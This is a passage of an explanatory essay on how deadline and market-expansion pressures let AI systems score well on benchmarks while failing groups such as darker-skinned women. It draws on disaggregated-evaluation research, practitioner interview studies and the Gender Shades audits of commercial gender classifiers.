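# How speed and scale pressures produce AI systems that pass benchmarks and fail particular groups

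## What it means for a system to pass its tests and fail a group

Developers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running them on the same test and ranking them by score. A system can rank near the top and still make far more mistakes for some groups than for others, such as women, people with darker skin, speakers of some dialects, or people in a crisis. Researchers have found this pattern in commercial software that guesses gender from a photograph (the *Gender Shades* study of 2018), in speech recognition, and in a system that selects patients for extra medical care. A common explanation is that companies release their systems too soon, and to too many people at once, to notice which groups they fail. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations.

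### Benchmarks and the two kinds of error

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric combines the successes and failures on individual items into one number for the whole dataset, the aggregate score. This is usually accuracy, the share of items that the system gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between reading that number as how well the system does on these particular questions and reading it as how well it would do on the larger universe of questions like them. A buyer usually wants the second figure, but neither is the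 accuracy that a given person can expect.

A system with a yes-or-no output can make two kinds of error. When software examines photographs of moles for skin cancer, a false positive is a healthy mole that it flags, and a false negative is a cancer that it misses. The two errors cause different harms, and different people care about them. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the example of software that predicts who will commit crimes. Police may want few false negatives so that they miss nobody dangerous, while the communities under watch may want few false positives because each one puts an innocent person under suspicion.

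Two groups can therefore have the same accuracy but suffer different harms. For example, the mole software could err on 10% of people in each group, with every error a missed cancer in one group and a needless referral in the other. For this reason, a performance gap always means a difference between two groups in a stated rate, such as the false negative rate.

Disaggregated evaluation is the way to find such gaps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires this of clinical trials, by race, gender and age. The idea is simple, but carrying it out involves many design choices.

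### The arithmetic of an aggregate score

An overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the test:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_{g} (\text{share of the test})_g \times (\text{error})_g$$

Suppose 95% of the test items come from group A, where the system errs 1% of the time, and 5% come from group B, where it errs 20% of the time.

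| Group | Share of the test | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 0.95 points |
| B | 5% | 20% | 1.00 point |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.95% | 1.95 points |

The developer reports a system that is about 98% accurate. But it fails one in five people in group B, an error rate 19 percentage points higher than for everyone else. Group B accounts for slightly more than half of the mistakes, though it makes up only 5% of the items.

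Someone who sees only the 98% can infer very little about group B. If the system made no errors on group A, its error rate on group B could be 39% (1.95 divided by 0.05) with the same overall figure. If a group made up 1% of the test, the system could fail every member and still earn this score. Barocas and colleagues give an example in which a system gets all 90 items from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, for an accuracy of 90%.

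The formula also affects what developers work on. An update could cut group A's error from 1% to 0.4% while raising group B's from 20% to 30%. Overall error would fall from 1.95% to 1.88%, so the update would count as progress on a leaderboard. A developer trying to lower the average error has some reason to help group B, since halving its original error rate would cut overall error by half a percentage point, about as much as halving group A's. But she has to know that group B has these errors, which the average does not show.

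The shares in the formula come from the test, not from the place where the system is used. In a region where half the people belong to group B, the same system would have an error rate of 10.5%.

Averages mislead in some cases but not others. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) broke benchmark results down by subject and found that the ranking of models in biology held up in the subfields, with one exception. But on quantum mechanics, a small language model with a weak overall score of 24.5% beat a larger model from the same family by 56.5% to 34.8%. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) expect averages to hide similar differences between demographic groups. This is an inference from work on subject areas, but the arithmetic of averages gives them good grounds for it.

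### Missing, averaged away, or wrongly tested

People who call a benchmark "biased" may mean any of three problems, and the remedies have little in common. All three are failures of the test, which are separate from the causes of the system's poor performance for the group. For instance, too few examples in the training data can make a system bad at recognising certain faces, and a poor test then keeps anyone from finding out.

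The group may be missing from the test. In the example above, dropping group B's items lowers the overall error from 1.95% to 1%, although the system hasn't changed. Reanalyzing the results can't reveal errors on cases the test never contained, so someone has to collect new items. A test can also include the group but leave out the conditions in which the system fails it. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting does more damage to face detection for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. An evaluation that uses only well-lit photographs will miss this, even if half of the people in them have dark skin.

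A group may also be included in the test but have its results hidden by the average, as with group B in the table. The evidence is already in the results, but nobody has broken them down by group. If the test items have group labels, doing so takes almost no work. The same problem can affect an intersectional group (one defined by two or more attributes together), as when a developer reports results for women and for Black people but not for Black women.

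Outsiders can seldom break results down by group themselves. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose models, on a scale from 0 to 3 where 1 meant a vague mention. The average score for reporting differences in performance between groups rose above 1 in only one quarter from 2018 to 2025. The scores measure what developers disclosed, and some may have run tests they did not publish.

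The third possibility, that the test measures the wrong task for the group, is harder to detect because a disaggregated evaluation can miss it too. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using human assessors' ratings of earlier candidates. The model rates women low, and collecting many more examples of women doesn't help because the problem is in the ratings. Suppose he then tests the model against ratings from the same assessors. A model that faithfully reproduces their prejudice will look as accurate for women as for men. The same problem occurs in medicine. If doctors miss a condition more often in women, a diagnosis is a poor stand-in for having the condition, and a model that predicts diagnoses well will repeat the doctors' oversights.

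A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% came with a justification of their construct validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark easily, at the expense of what they want to know.

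### Speed pressure and scale pressure

Speed pressure and scale pressure can occur separately, though critics of the AI industry tend to mention them together. Speed pressure is the incentive to release sooner, which shortens the time for testing and repair. A product manager in Madaio, Egede and colleagues' *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022) described it as being asked to "ship more faster". Scale pressure is the incentive to serve more people, places and uses at lower cost with one system. A company that spends three years validating a diagnostic model and then installs it in forty countries faces mostly scale pressure, while a start-up racing to launch in a single clinic faces mostly speed pressure.

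Speed pressure probably has the most effect on who is included in the test data. Reusing a dataset takes less time and money than building one, as Barocas and colleagues point out, so a team with three weeks left will reuse one, and existing datasets often include too few people from small or intersectional groups. Deadlines have less effect on whether a team reports only an average score, since splitting the score by group is quick once the labels exist. But a team that discovers a 19-point gap between groups in the last week has to choose between fixing it and launching on time. Deadlines also encourage teams to test the wrong task, because using a label already in a database is faster than talking to a group's members or watching the system in use to find out what a good result would be for them.

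Scale pressure changes who uses the system while the benchmark stays the same. Each new country or language can bring in groups that the benchmark has no items for. Growth also shrinks each small group's share of all users. If a system has 100 million users and fails 20% of a group of 100,000, it fails 20,000 people, but those failures add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate.

When one model serves many uses, the developer's test is also more likely to be unsuitable for some of them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital and retailer that use the same vision model, one to diagnose skin cancer and the other to process returned goods. Lower accuracy on darker skin would harm the hospital's patients. The retailer is concerned about fraud, and a test that suited it might include no images of skin.

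A single model for everybody can have drawbacks even when the test is good. Suresh and Guttag cite HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders, so one model for predicting complications may not be the best available for any group, even with equal numbers of patients from each. Scale can also help, because a company with 100 million users can spread the cost of a proper test set across all of them, which a small firm cannot do.

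### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that pressure for speed and scale leads developers to release systems that pass their benchmarks and fail particular groups, and that the same developers would have found and repaired many of those failures with more time or a narrower release. Without the second part, the claim is only that hurried companies sometimes ship flawed products, which hardly anyone would dispute.

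*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that competition systematically undermines investment in AI safety in general, and that developers often cut planned evaluations short in response to rivals' announcements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found similar concern when they surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of 24 risks. The definition included rapid development and deployment that make the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely. Because the rating reflects concern about harms of every kind, it cannot show that haste caused any particular performance gap.

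*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), although it is about catastrophe, sets a better standard of proof by requiring that the effects of competition be established in each setting. Competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can push the other way. Companies' public statements are little help in establishing these effects. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Almost none acknowledged racing to deploy AI as a risk, while 85% of the general-purpose AI developers among them acknowledged discrimination as one.

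At least four other explanations could account for the same failures, alone or together with haste:

- Missing data. The developer would have tested the group but had no suitable items, perhaps because privacy rules stood in the way of recording race or gender. Extra time helps only if the developer can spend it on collecting data.
- Lack of expertise. Nobody on the team knew which groups to check or how to check them. Among the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed, one complained of a lack of research staff and another of a lack of meaningful evaluations. If this is the main cause, unhurried teams should produce the same gaps.
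- Deliberate trade-offs. The developer knew of the gap, or chose not to look, because something else mattered more. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A later deadline would not alter that calculation.
- Social inequality already present in the data. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, and many people would still have objected. Error rates can differ for a related reason. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that where the data for two groups follow different distributions, even a model that does as well as possible for each will generally not do equally well for both.

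Haste and missing data are the hardest of these to tell apart. In Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical example, the hiring engineer has a colleague who is building a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She spends a week collecting pictures of women, and the detector improves. If it had launched a week earlier, one observer could have blamed the deadline and another the dataset, and both would have been right. Even with an extra year, the hiring engineer could not have fixed his system by collecting more examples with the same skewed ratings.

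## How deadlines and market priorities decide what gets tested

The engineer could fix the smile detector because she had a spare week and knew what to do with it. In a real company, she would get that week only if the release date allowed it. Someone would also have to pay for the extra pictures, and the team would have to consider women a group worth checking. If the detector hadn't improved by the end of the week, she would need someone with the power to delay the release.

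Madaio and colleagues studied how product teams make these decisions by working with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a product manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops in which the team planned a disaggregated evaluation of its own product. It had to decide what good performance meant, who was most likely to get bad performance, and what data would reveal it. Seven of the ten teams completed both workshops. The researchers encouraged them to keep planning during the two to six weeks between sessions. None discussed the plan in that time, though some were doing other fairness work.

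### The release date and the budget

Product teams usually control the release date, and the staff who check for harm have to fit their work around it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The product teams these people dealt with set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, and preferred to release a basic version early and improve it later. One manager tried to track upcoming launches but found that some of the dates were secret.

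An applied scientist who came in to help with a major launch recalled being told that shipping was three months away and, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Three months may be too short to build a new dataset, but the bigger problem was that the launch date would stay the same whatever the scientist found.

In Madaio and colleagues' study, much of the rush came from expansion. People on every team felt pressure to take their product into new countries and regions, and many teams felt they had to do so before assessing its fairness. The manager who described having to "ship more faster" was complaining about having to support every language and locale at once. Here the pressure to scale creates pressure to move fast, because each new market needs its own test data and launches are not delayed to collect it.

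That manager's team had no budget for tests that required new data or labels. A colleague said they took whatever data they could get. Three of the teams had used or considered using data from their own company's employees, which is quick and cheap to collect. An applied scientist on one of these teams pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

Money was one obstacle, and company privacy rules were another because they restricted the collection of demographic data. A member of one team doubted that the team had any approved way to collect the data it needed. A later release date would not have helped that team unless someone also changed the rules or found a way to work within them.

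When teams asked for money to run a disaggregated evaluation, senior managers first wanted evidence that the product served some group badly, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. One product manager wished for a case study to show senior managers, in which another team had measured a gap and closed it by collecting a little more data and adjusting the training.

Requiring evidence of a problem before spending money on it is probably worst for groups missing from the test data. If a group is in the data and labeled, an engineer can calculate its error rate and show it to a vice-president. If the group is missing, someone has to pay for data before anyone can measure the error rate. A company with this requirement will therefore tend to find failures hidden by its averages but overlook those affecting groups that its datasets leave out.

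Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that product teams gave them unusual freedom to change models during a crisis, and one engineer described a temporary fix that grew into a longer project. But that freedom only helps groups whose problems become a crisis for the company.

### Which groups the team picks

Each team in the workshops listed more people who might get poor results than one evaluation could cover, so it had to choose among them. This choice caused more argument than any other part of the workshops.

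Several participants wanted to start with the groups that would be harmed most seriously. Many teams had no process for asking those people about their experiences, so they had to guess. One participant suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group, which favours large groups. By that method, a harm rated 10 that affects 1% of users ranks below a harm rated 1 that affects 20%.

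Other criteria had less to do with harm. Three of the seven teams considered how easy a gap would be to fix. One participant gave the example of British English, which the team could handle quickly, although its speakers are probably not the people the product serves worst. Teams also leaned towards groups they already had data from or worked with. This can turn out well. On a team whose software picked out skills from résumés, one member wanted to prioritise people who dictate their résumés because the team was already working on accessibility.

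Participants also ranked groups by how much bad publicity could damage the company, imagining a newspaper headline or a user's post going viral. This sometimes led them to a group with a strong claim on other grounds. One applied scientist rated speakers of African American English high for severity of harm and medium or high for publicity. But the method depends on people noticing a failure and being able to publicize it. If a fraud detector blocks someone's bank transfer, they may never learn that it blocks people like them more often.

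Participants on almost every team said that their company ranked markets in tiers and launched in the most valuable ones first. One product manager described starting with English in the United States and Canada, then moving through tier 1, tier 2 and tier 3 languages, mostly according to the business opportunity. Participants said that launches followed market priorities and did not seem to depend on disaggregated evaluations, although a staggered launch is in theory good for testing because a team can learn from one market before moving to the next.

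The same manager worried that if a feature that makes people more productive reaches a language in tier 3, the bottom tier, two years late, speakers of that language fall further behind. This complicates the case for slowing down, because those speakers can be harmed both by a late launch and by a product that nobody tested in their language. Delaying the launch until the test is ready would reduce the second harm but increase the first.

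Customers can also determine what the test measures. The fraud-detection team in the study sold to companies that ran money-transfer platforms. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, while the business side did not want it to flag almost every client. The dispute came close to what one participant called "a literal fight", and the team eventually adopted the commercial view. The people whose transfers the model might block by mistake had no say, though they may have benefited, since a less strict model produces fewer false positives. But neither side asked whether the remaining false positives fell mostly on one group.

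At the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics staff often won support by presenting their work as a way to improve the product. Managers judged improvements by the number of users affected, so work for a small group of users was hard to justify, however badly the product served them.

### Who can stop a release

At most of these companies, the product team made the final decision. Ethics staff could measure a problem and recommend a repair, but they had little authority to require it. They had more success with measurement because it didn't interfere with product goals. One company added a fairness metric to its A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product by trying them on different users. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said.

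Some companies had gone further and made an ethics review part of every release, alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. The product team submitted documents, which could include performance and fairness measurements, and named reviewers had to approve each stage. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and leave slower fixes for a later version. This gave ethics staff more bargaining power, though not always enough. The scientist told to "do your best" worked at a company with established guidelines and release procedures.

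Deadlines also influenced how teams fixed problems. Before publicly demonstrating some new products, one company added a list of blocked words that broke other systems at the company. A blocklist is quick to add, while collecting new training data might take months. An applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose this kind of patch nine times out of ten if no responsible AI staff were involved.

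Participants said that a legal requirement could override objections from executives, which made lawyers the most effective allies for fairness work. Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in advertising or on documenting models because of existing or expected laws. A manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fairness conflicted strongly with the product's goals, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

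Several people in these jobs thought they should supply information and let product managers decide, rather than hold a veto themselves, since somebody has to weigh a fairness problem against the product's cost and its benefits to users. That division of labour is reasonable if the product manager has a reason to care about the group in question, but it isn't clear why she would when all her targets concern growth and the launch date.

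### What has changed, and where teams differ

Companies have become more organised about this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and related concerns. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles, set procedures for fairness testing, internal policies, and software toolkits that teams use in their normal work. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

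More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Companies tend to assign engineers to building the model first, which leaves few to test it for fairness. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still said unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies because many were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team.

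Madaio and colleagues' 2022 account still looks current, although a team at a large company is now more likely to have a procedure for the test and someone whose job is to run it. It is less clear whether this holds at the companies that build the most advanced models. Few of the 161 studies focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

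Some practitioners would delay a delivery to protect fairness. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, asked 26 practitioners how they weighed fairness against performance, ease of use and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision. "Fairness is the last priority," one said. Six treated it as negotiable, including one who would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. The other four put fairness first, and at least two of them would extend a deadline for it.

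Those four suggest that some teams can move deadlines that others treat as fixed. They may have had patient clients, though, and the interviews can't show whether their systems had smaller performance gaps than the other teams' systems.

The same study suggests that teams often do not know whether their systems perform worse for some groups. Only three of the 26 described using fairness metrics, such as comparisons of error rates between groups, while eleven relied on ordinary performance scores such as accuracy. One participant, whose team had struggled to find enough images of women and dark-skinned people, said the team did not measure fairness because its main concern was performance.

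### A model of the race

Companies might skip tests even if everyone in them would prefer to run them. Formal models of competition show how this could happen. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses one that it takes from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Two companies race over a series of rounds. In each round, both choose between Safe and Unsafe development before they know the other's choice. Unsafe always pays more in that round, whatever the rival does, but it adds to a risk that the company carries forward. A random draw then decides whether the company keeps what it has earned or loses everything, including any prize from the race. If $r$ is the probability of losing everything,

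$$\text{expected payoff} = (1 - r) \times (\text{earnings from all rounds} + \text{share of the prize})$$

A single round with invented numbers shows the problem. The table gives one company's total earnings before the draw.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses Safe | 100 | 70 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 130 | 90 |

Suppose Safe carries no risk and Unsafe carries a 15% chance of losing everything. Unsafe is worth 110.5 on average (85% of 130) against a Safe rival, compared with 100 for Safe. It is worth 76.5 against an Unsafe rival, compared with 70 for Safe. Both companies therefore choose Unsafe and expect 76.5 each, though they would have had 100 each if both had chosen Safe. If the risk rises to 25%, Unsafe is worth 97.5 against a Safe rival and 67.5 against an Unsafe one, so both choose Safe.

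Now let Unsafe mean launching without testing the product on particular groups. The risk $r$ is then the chance that the company itself faces consequences for the failures it missed. For many groups this must be close to zero. When a transcription system garbles somebody's dialect, the speaker is harmed and the company may never hear about it. If $r$ is zero, a company gains by skipping the test even against a rival that tests everything, and a company with no rivals would have much the same reason to save the money. Ending the race would then do little for the group, but raising $r$ would do more, which fits what Ahlawat and colleagues heard about lawyers.

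The model is crude for this purpose because a product that fails one group rarely costs a company everything it has earned. Testing can also improve a product and win customers, as some of the ethics staff argued to their colleagues, so the Safe choice would not always pay less in the short run.

A second model, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), deals with the release date itself. It considers an AI laboratory whose new system would help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. The laboratory can give defenders access first, and it decides how long their head start should be by weighing the added protection against the cost of delay. A company could make a similar calculation about giving early access to testers from groups that its benchmark leaves out. The benefit would have to come from fixing problems during the waiting period, however, because these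 testers have no opponent to get ahead of.

### Would more time have closed the gaps?

Interviews are good evidence of how people explain their decisions. An outsider could hardly have learned that a customer chose the fraud detector's metric unless somebody on the team said so. But researchers can't tell from interviews how many failures extra time would have prevented, because they don't see what the same team would have done with another month.

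Who agrees to take part also matters. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, and six of the seven teams in their workshops worked on language technology. People who care about fairness may be more frustrated by deadlines than their colleagues are, and more willing to blame deadlines.

Other recent works blame speed directly. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine practitioners, whose accounts pointed to pressure for speed and efficiency as one source of bias. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, used public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition weakens ethical oversight. These interviews and documents cannot show whether a slower company would have had a smaller performance gap.

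Whether practitioners mention deadlines depends on what they are asked. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness hard to identify or apply, 12 of the 26 practitioners named problems with data and only one named lack of time. Yet some of the same people put deadlines ahead of fairness when asked about trade-offs. A lack of data and a lack of time can be the same problem, as with the smile detector.

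Lack of expertise is at least as well documented as lack of time. Of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review, more than 120 report that practitioners, even those with responsible AI duties, often lack the knowledge or training to do the work well. More than 120 also report that the work has low priority, so at least 81 report both, and counting papers cannot separate the two explanations.

Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other columns. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. An extra month would not have prevented these errors unless someone had used it to train the practitioners.

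There is also some evidence that companies make these trade-offs deliberately. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants who worked on generative AI said that people at their companies had known before release about certain problems that later dominated the news, but had not prioritized fixing them. The companies would have learned nothing new about these problems from more testing, though more time might have helped if managers had chosen to use it for repairs.

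*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing these explanations. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million predictions. Biased training data caused most of the bias, but a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when given better data.

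Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's experiment is stronger evidence than interviews that data matters, but it doesn't rule out haste as a cause. The researchers gave the engineers their data, whereas a company in a hurry may settle for a biased dataset. The experiment can't show how often that happens because it did not vary the time available for testing.

A direct test would give similar teams the same product and budget but different amounts of time, and count the gaps each team found and repaired. None of the studies above did this, and Deng and colleagues found only two papers with controlled experiments of any kind. Companies could get some evidence without an experiment by comparing the error rates for each group in products delayed for unrelated reasons, such as late hardware, with those in similar products that launched on time. If the delayed products had gaps just as large, the teams probably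 lacked something other than time.

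## Why standard test sets miss some of the people a system will serve

If a test set leaves out a group of people, teams that reuse it without running other tests will not measure how well their systems work for that group.

### How a collection of photographs becomes a standard

The easiest photographs of faces to collect are those already online, and celebrities have thousands with their names attached. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), for years the main benchmark for face recognition, consists of such photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of LFW's faces were male and 83.5% white. The developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

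Nobody can look through 100 million photographs by hand, so the builders of large datasets often run face detection software first and keep the pictures where it finds a face. MegaFace's builders chose a million images from a Yahoo collection this way. If the detector misses dark-skinned faces, those faces never enter the benchmark, and later systems can score well without handling them. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told the US Congress that face software had made this mistake with her, failing to detect her until she put on a white mask.

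The US government released the IJB-A benchmark in 2015. Its builders had looked for faces from many parts of the world and had chosen the images without using a face detector. Yet when Buolamwini and Gebru labelled its 500 people by skin type, 79.6% had lighter skin. Only 4.4%, or about 22 people, were women with darker skin. In Adience, a 2014 benchmark for guessing age and gender, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

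Once many researchers report scores on a dataset, they have a reason to keep using it, because results on a new test would be hard to compare with earlier ones. They also keep the techniques that raise the score and drop those that don't. Researchers have worked this way for more than a decade with ImageNet, a 2010 benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of ImageNet's photographs come from a few Western countries. A technique that improved recognition only in Kenyan kitchens would hardly change the ImageNet score, so researchers would have little reason to adopt it.

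### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set because the existing ones contained too few women with darker skin. They used photographs of members of parliament, whose identities were public and whose pictures they could use freely. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) with high shares of women in parliament. Of the 1,270 people in the resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

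The researchers sorted people by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's rating on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They labelled people as male or female because the products they were testing offered only those two answers, though they noted that this leaves out many transgender people.

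In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. These were the error rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

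Darker-skinned women accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's mistakes. Breaking the results down by skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces overall, but the rate was below 1% for darker-skinned men and above 34% for darker-skinned women. Error rates also varied among darker-skinned women. Buolamwini told Congress that they reached 47% for women with skin types associated with being Black, on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time.

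On a test with the same mix of people as IJB-A, these error rates would have given Microsoft an overall error of 2.2% instead of 6.3%, Face++ 3.3% instead of 10.0%, and IBM 5.1% instead of 12.1%. The ranking would have stayed the same, so a buyer comparing the three products would have seen no sign of a problem.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since the European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, because its pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned members came from the same source. Microsoft's system made errors there only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. The South African subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate well, but the pattern matched the full results. The portraits were easier to classify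 than most real pictures because people faced the camera in steady light, so the researchers expected higher error rates elsewhere.

*Gender Shades* showed that the public test sets were skewed and that the companies' products failed darker-skinned women. None of the companies gave scores on existing gender benchmarks in their documentation or described their training data. The paper could not establish which tests they had run before release or whether they had been in a hurry, so its findings don't show that they missed the gap because their products had passed a skewed benchmark.

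### What happened after the companies were named

The researchers sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the performance gap between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups.

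| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days to release a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points | – |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points | – |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This did not require higher error rates for other groups. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and each named company's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

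All three companies repaired much of the problem within seven months of learning about it. This suggests that a lack of technical ability had not been the main obstacle, and that publicity gave them a reason to act. But a team three weeks from launch would not have had months to make repairs. IBM released its new version first and had the largest remaining gap. With only three companies this may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with thorough repairs taking longer.

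The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. Their gaps were about as large as the named companies' gaps had been a year earlier, but they might have improved too. The named companies might also have tuned their products to this test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the companies could have rebuilt the set from parliamentary websites using information in the paper.

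A third audit, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), used different photographs and tasks. In October 2019, it tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. On gender, the gap between groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had both faced public audits by then, and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not.

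The improvement on gender therefore extended beyond the parliamentary photographs. But when the same products guessed age, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points and again did worst on darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap on age was smaller, at 11.2 points, but it guessed correctly only 55% of the time overall. Twenty celebrities per group is a small sample, although a gap of 29 points is hard to explain by chance alone. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks on which they have been publicly tested.

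### Did the audits test the wrong thing?

Amazon rejected the follow-up audit's findings. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or whether someone is smiling, while facial recognition compares faces to check whether two pictures show the same person. The two use different technology and training data, so errors in one are poor evidence about the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about news coverage of the audit.

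The distinction between recognition and gender classification is correct, and it matters because police use recognition to look for suspects, while a company might use gender classification to sort a photo library. But *Gender Shades* had observed this distinction. Its title refers to gender classification, and its conclusion called for separate tests of identification and verification. According to DevClass, researchers who defended the audit in an open letter replied that it had aimed to show the need for intersectional testing. Buolamwini also urged Congress not to limit legislation to facial recognition, since facial analysis can also do harm, for example when police use it to search video by skin tone. The audits could not have established that face matching differs between groups, but US government tests published in December 2019 did find large differences.

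Wood also objected that the researchers had used an old version of the software and had not stated what confidence score they required before accepting an answer. Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnicities, found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. This may not contradict the audit, because the version was different and people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin type.

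Confidence scores can explain a large part of such disagreements. IBM ran its own version of the test on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with confidence scores above 99%. In 2017 its product's scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so a cutoff like this would probably exclude more of them than of any other group. Both figures can be accurate, but a customer whose software has to give an answer for every face will get an error rate closer to 16.97%.

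### Household photographs from around the world

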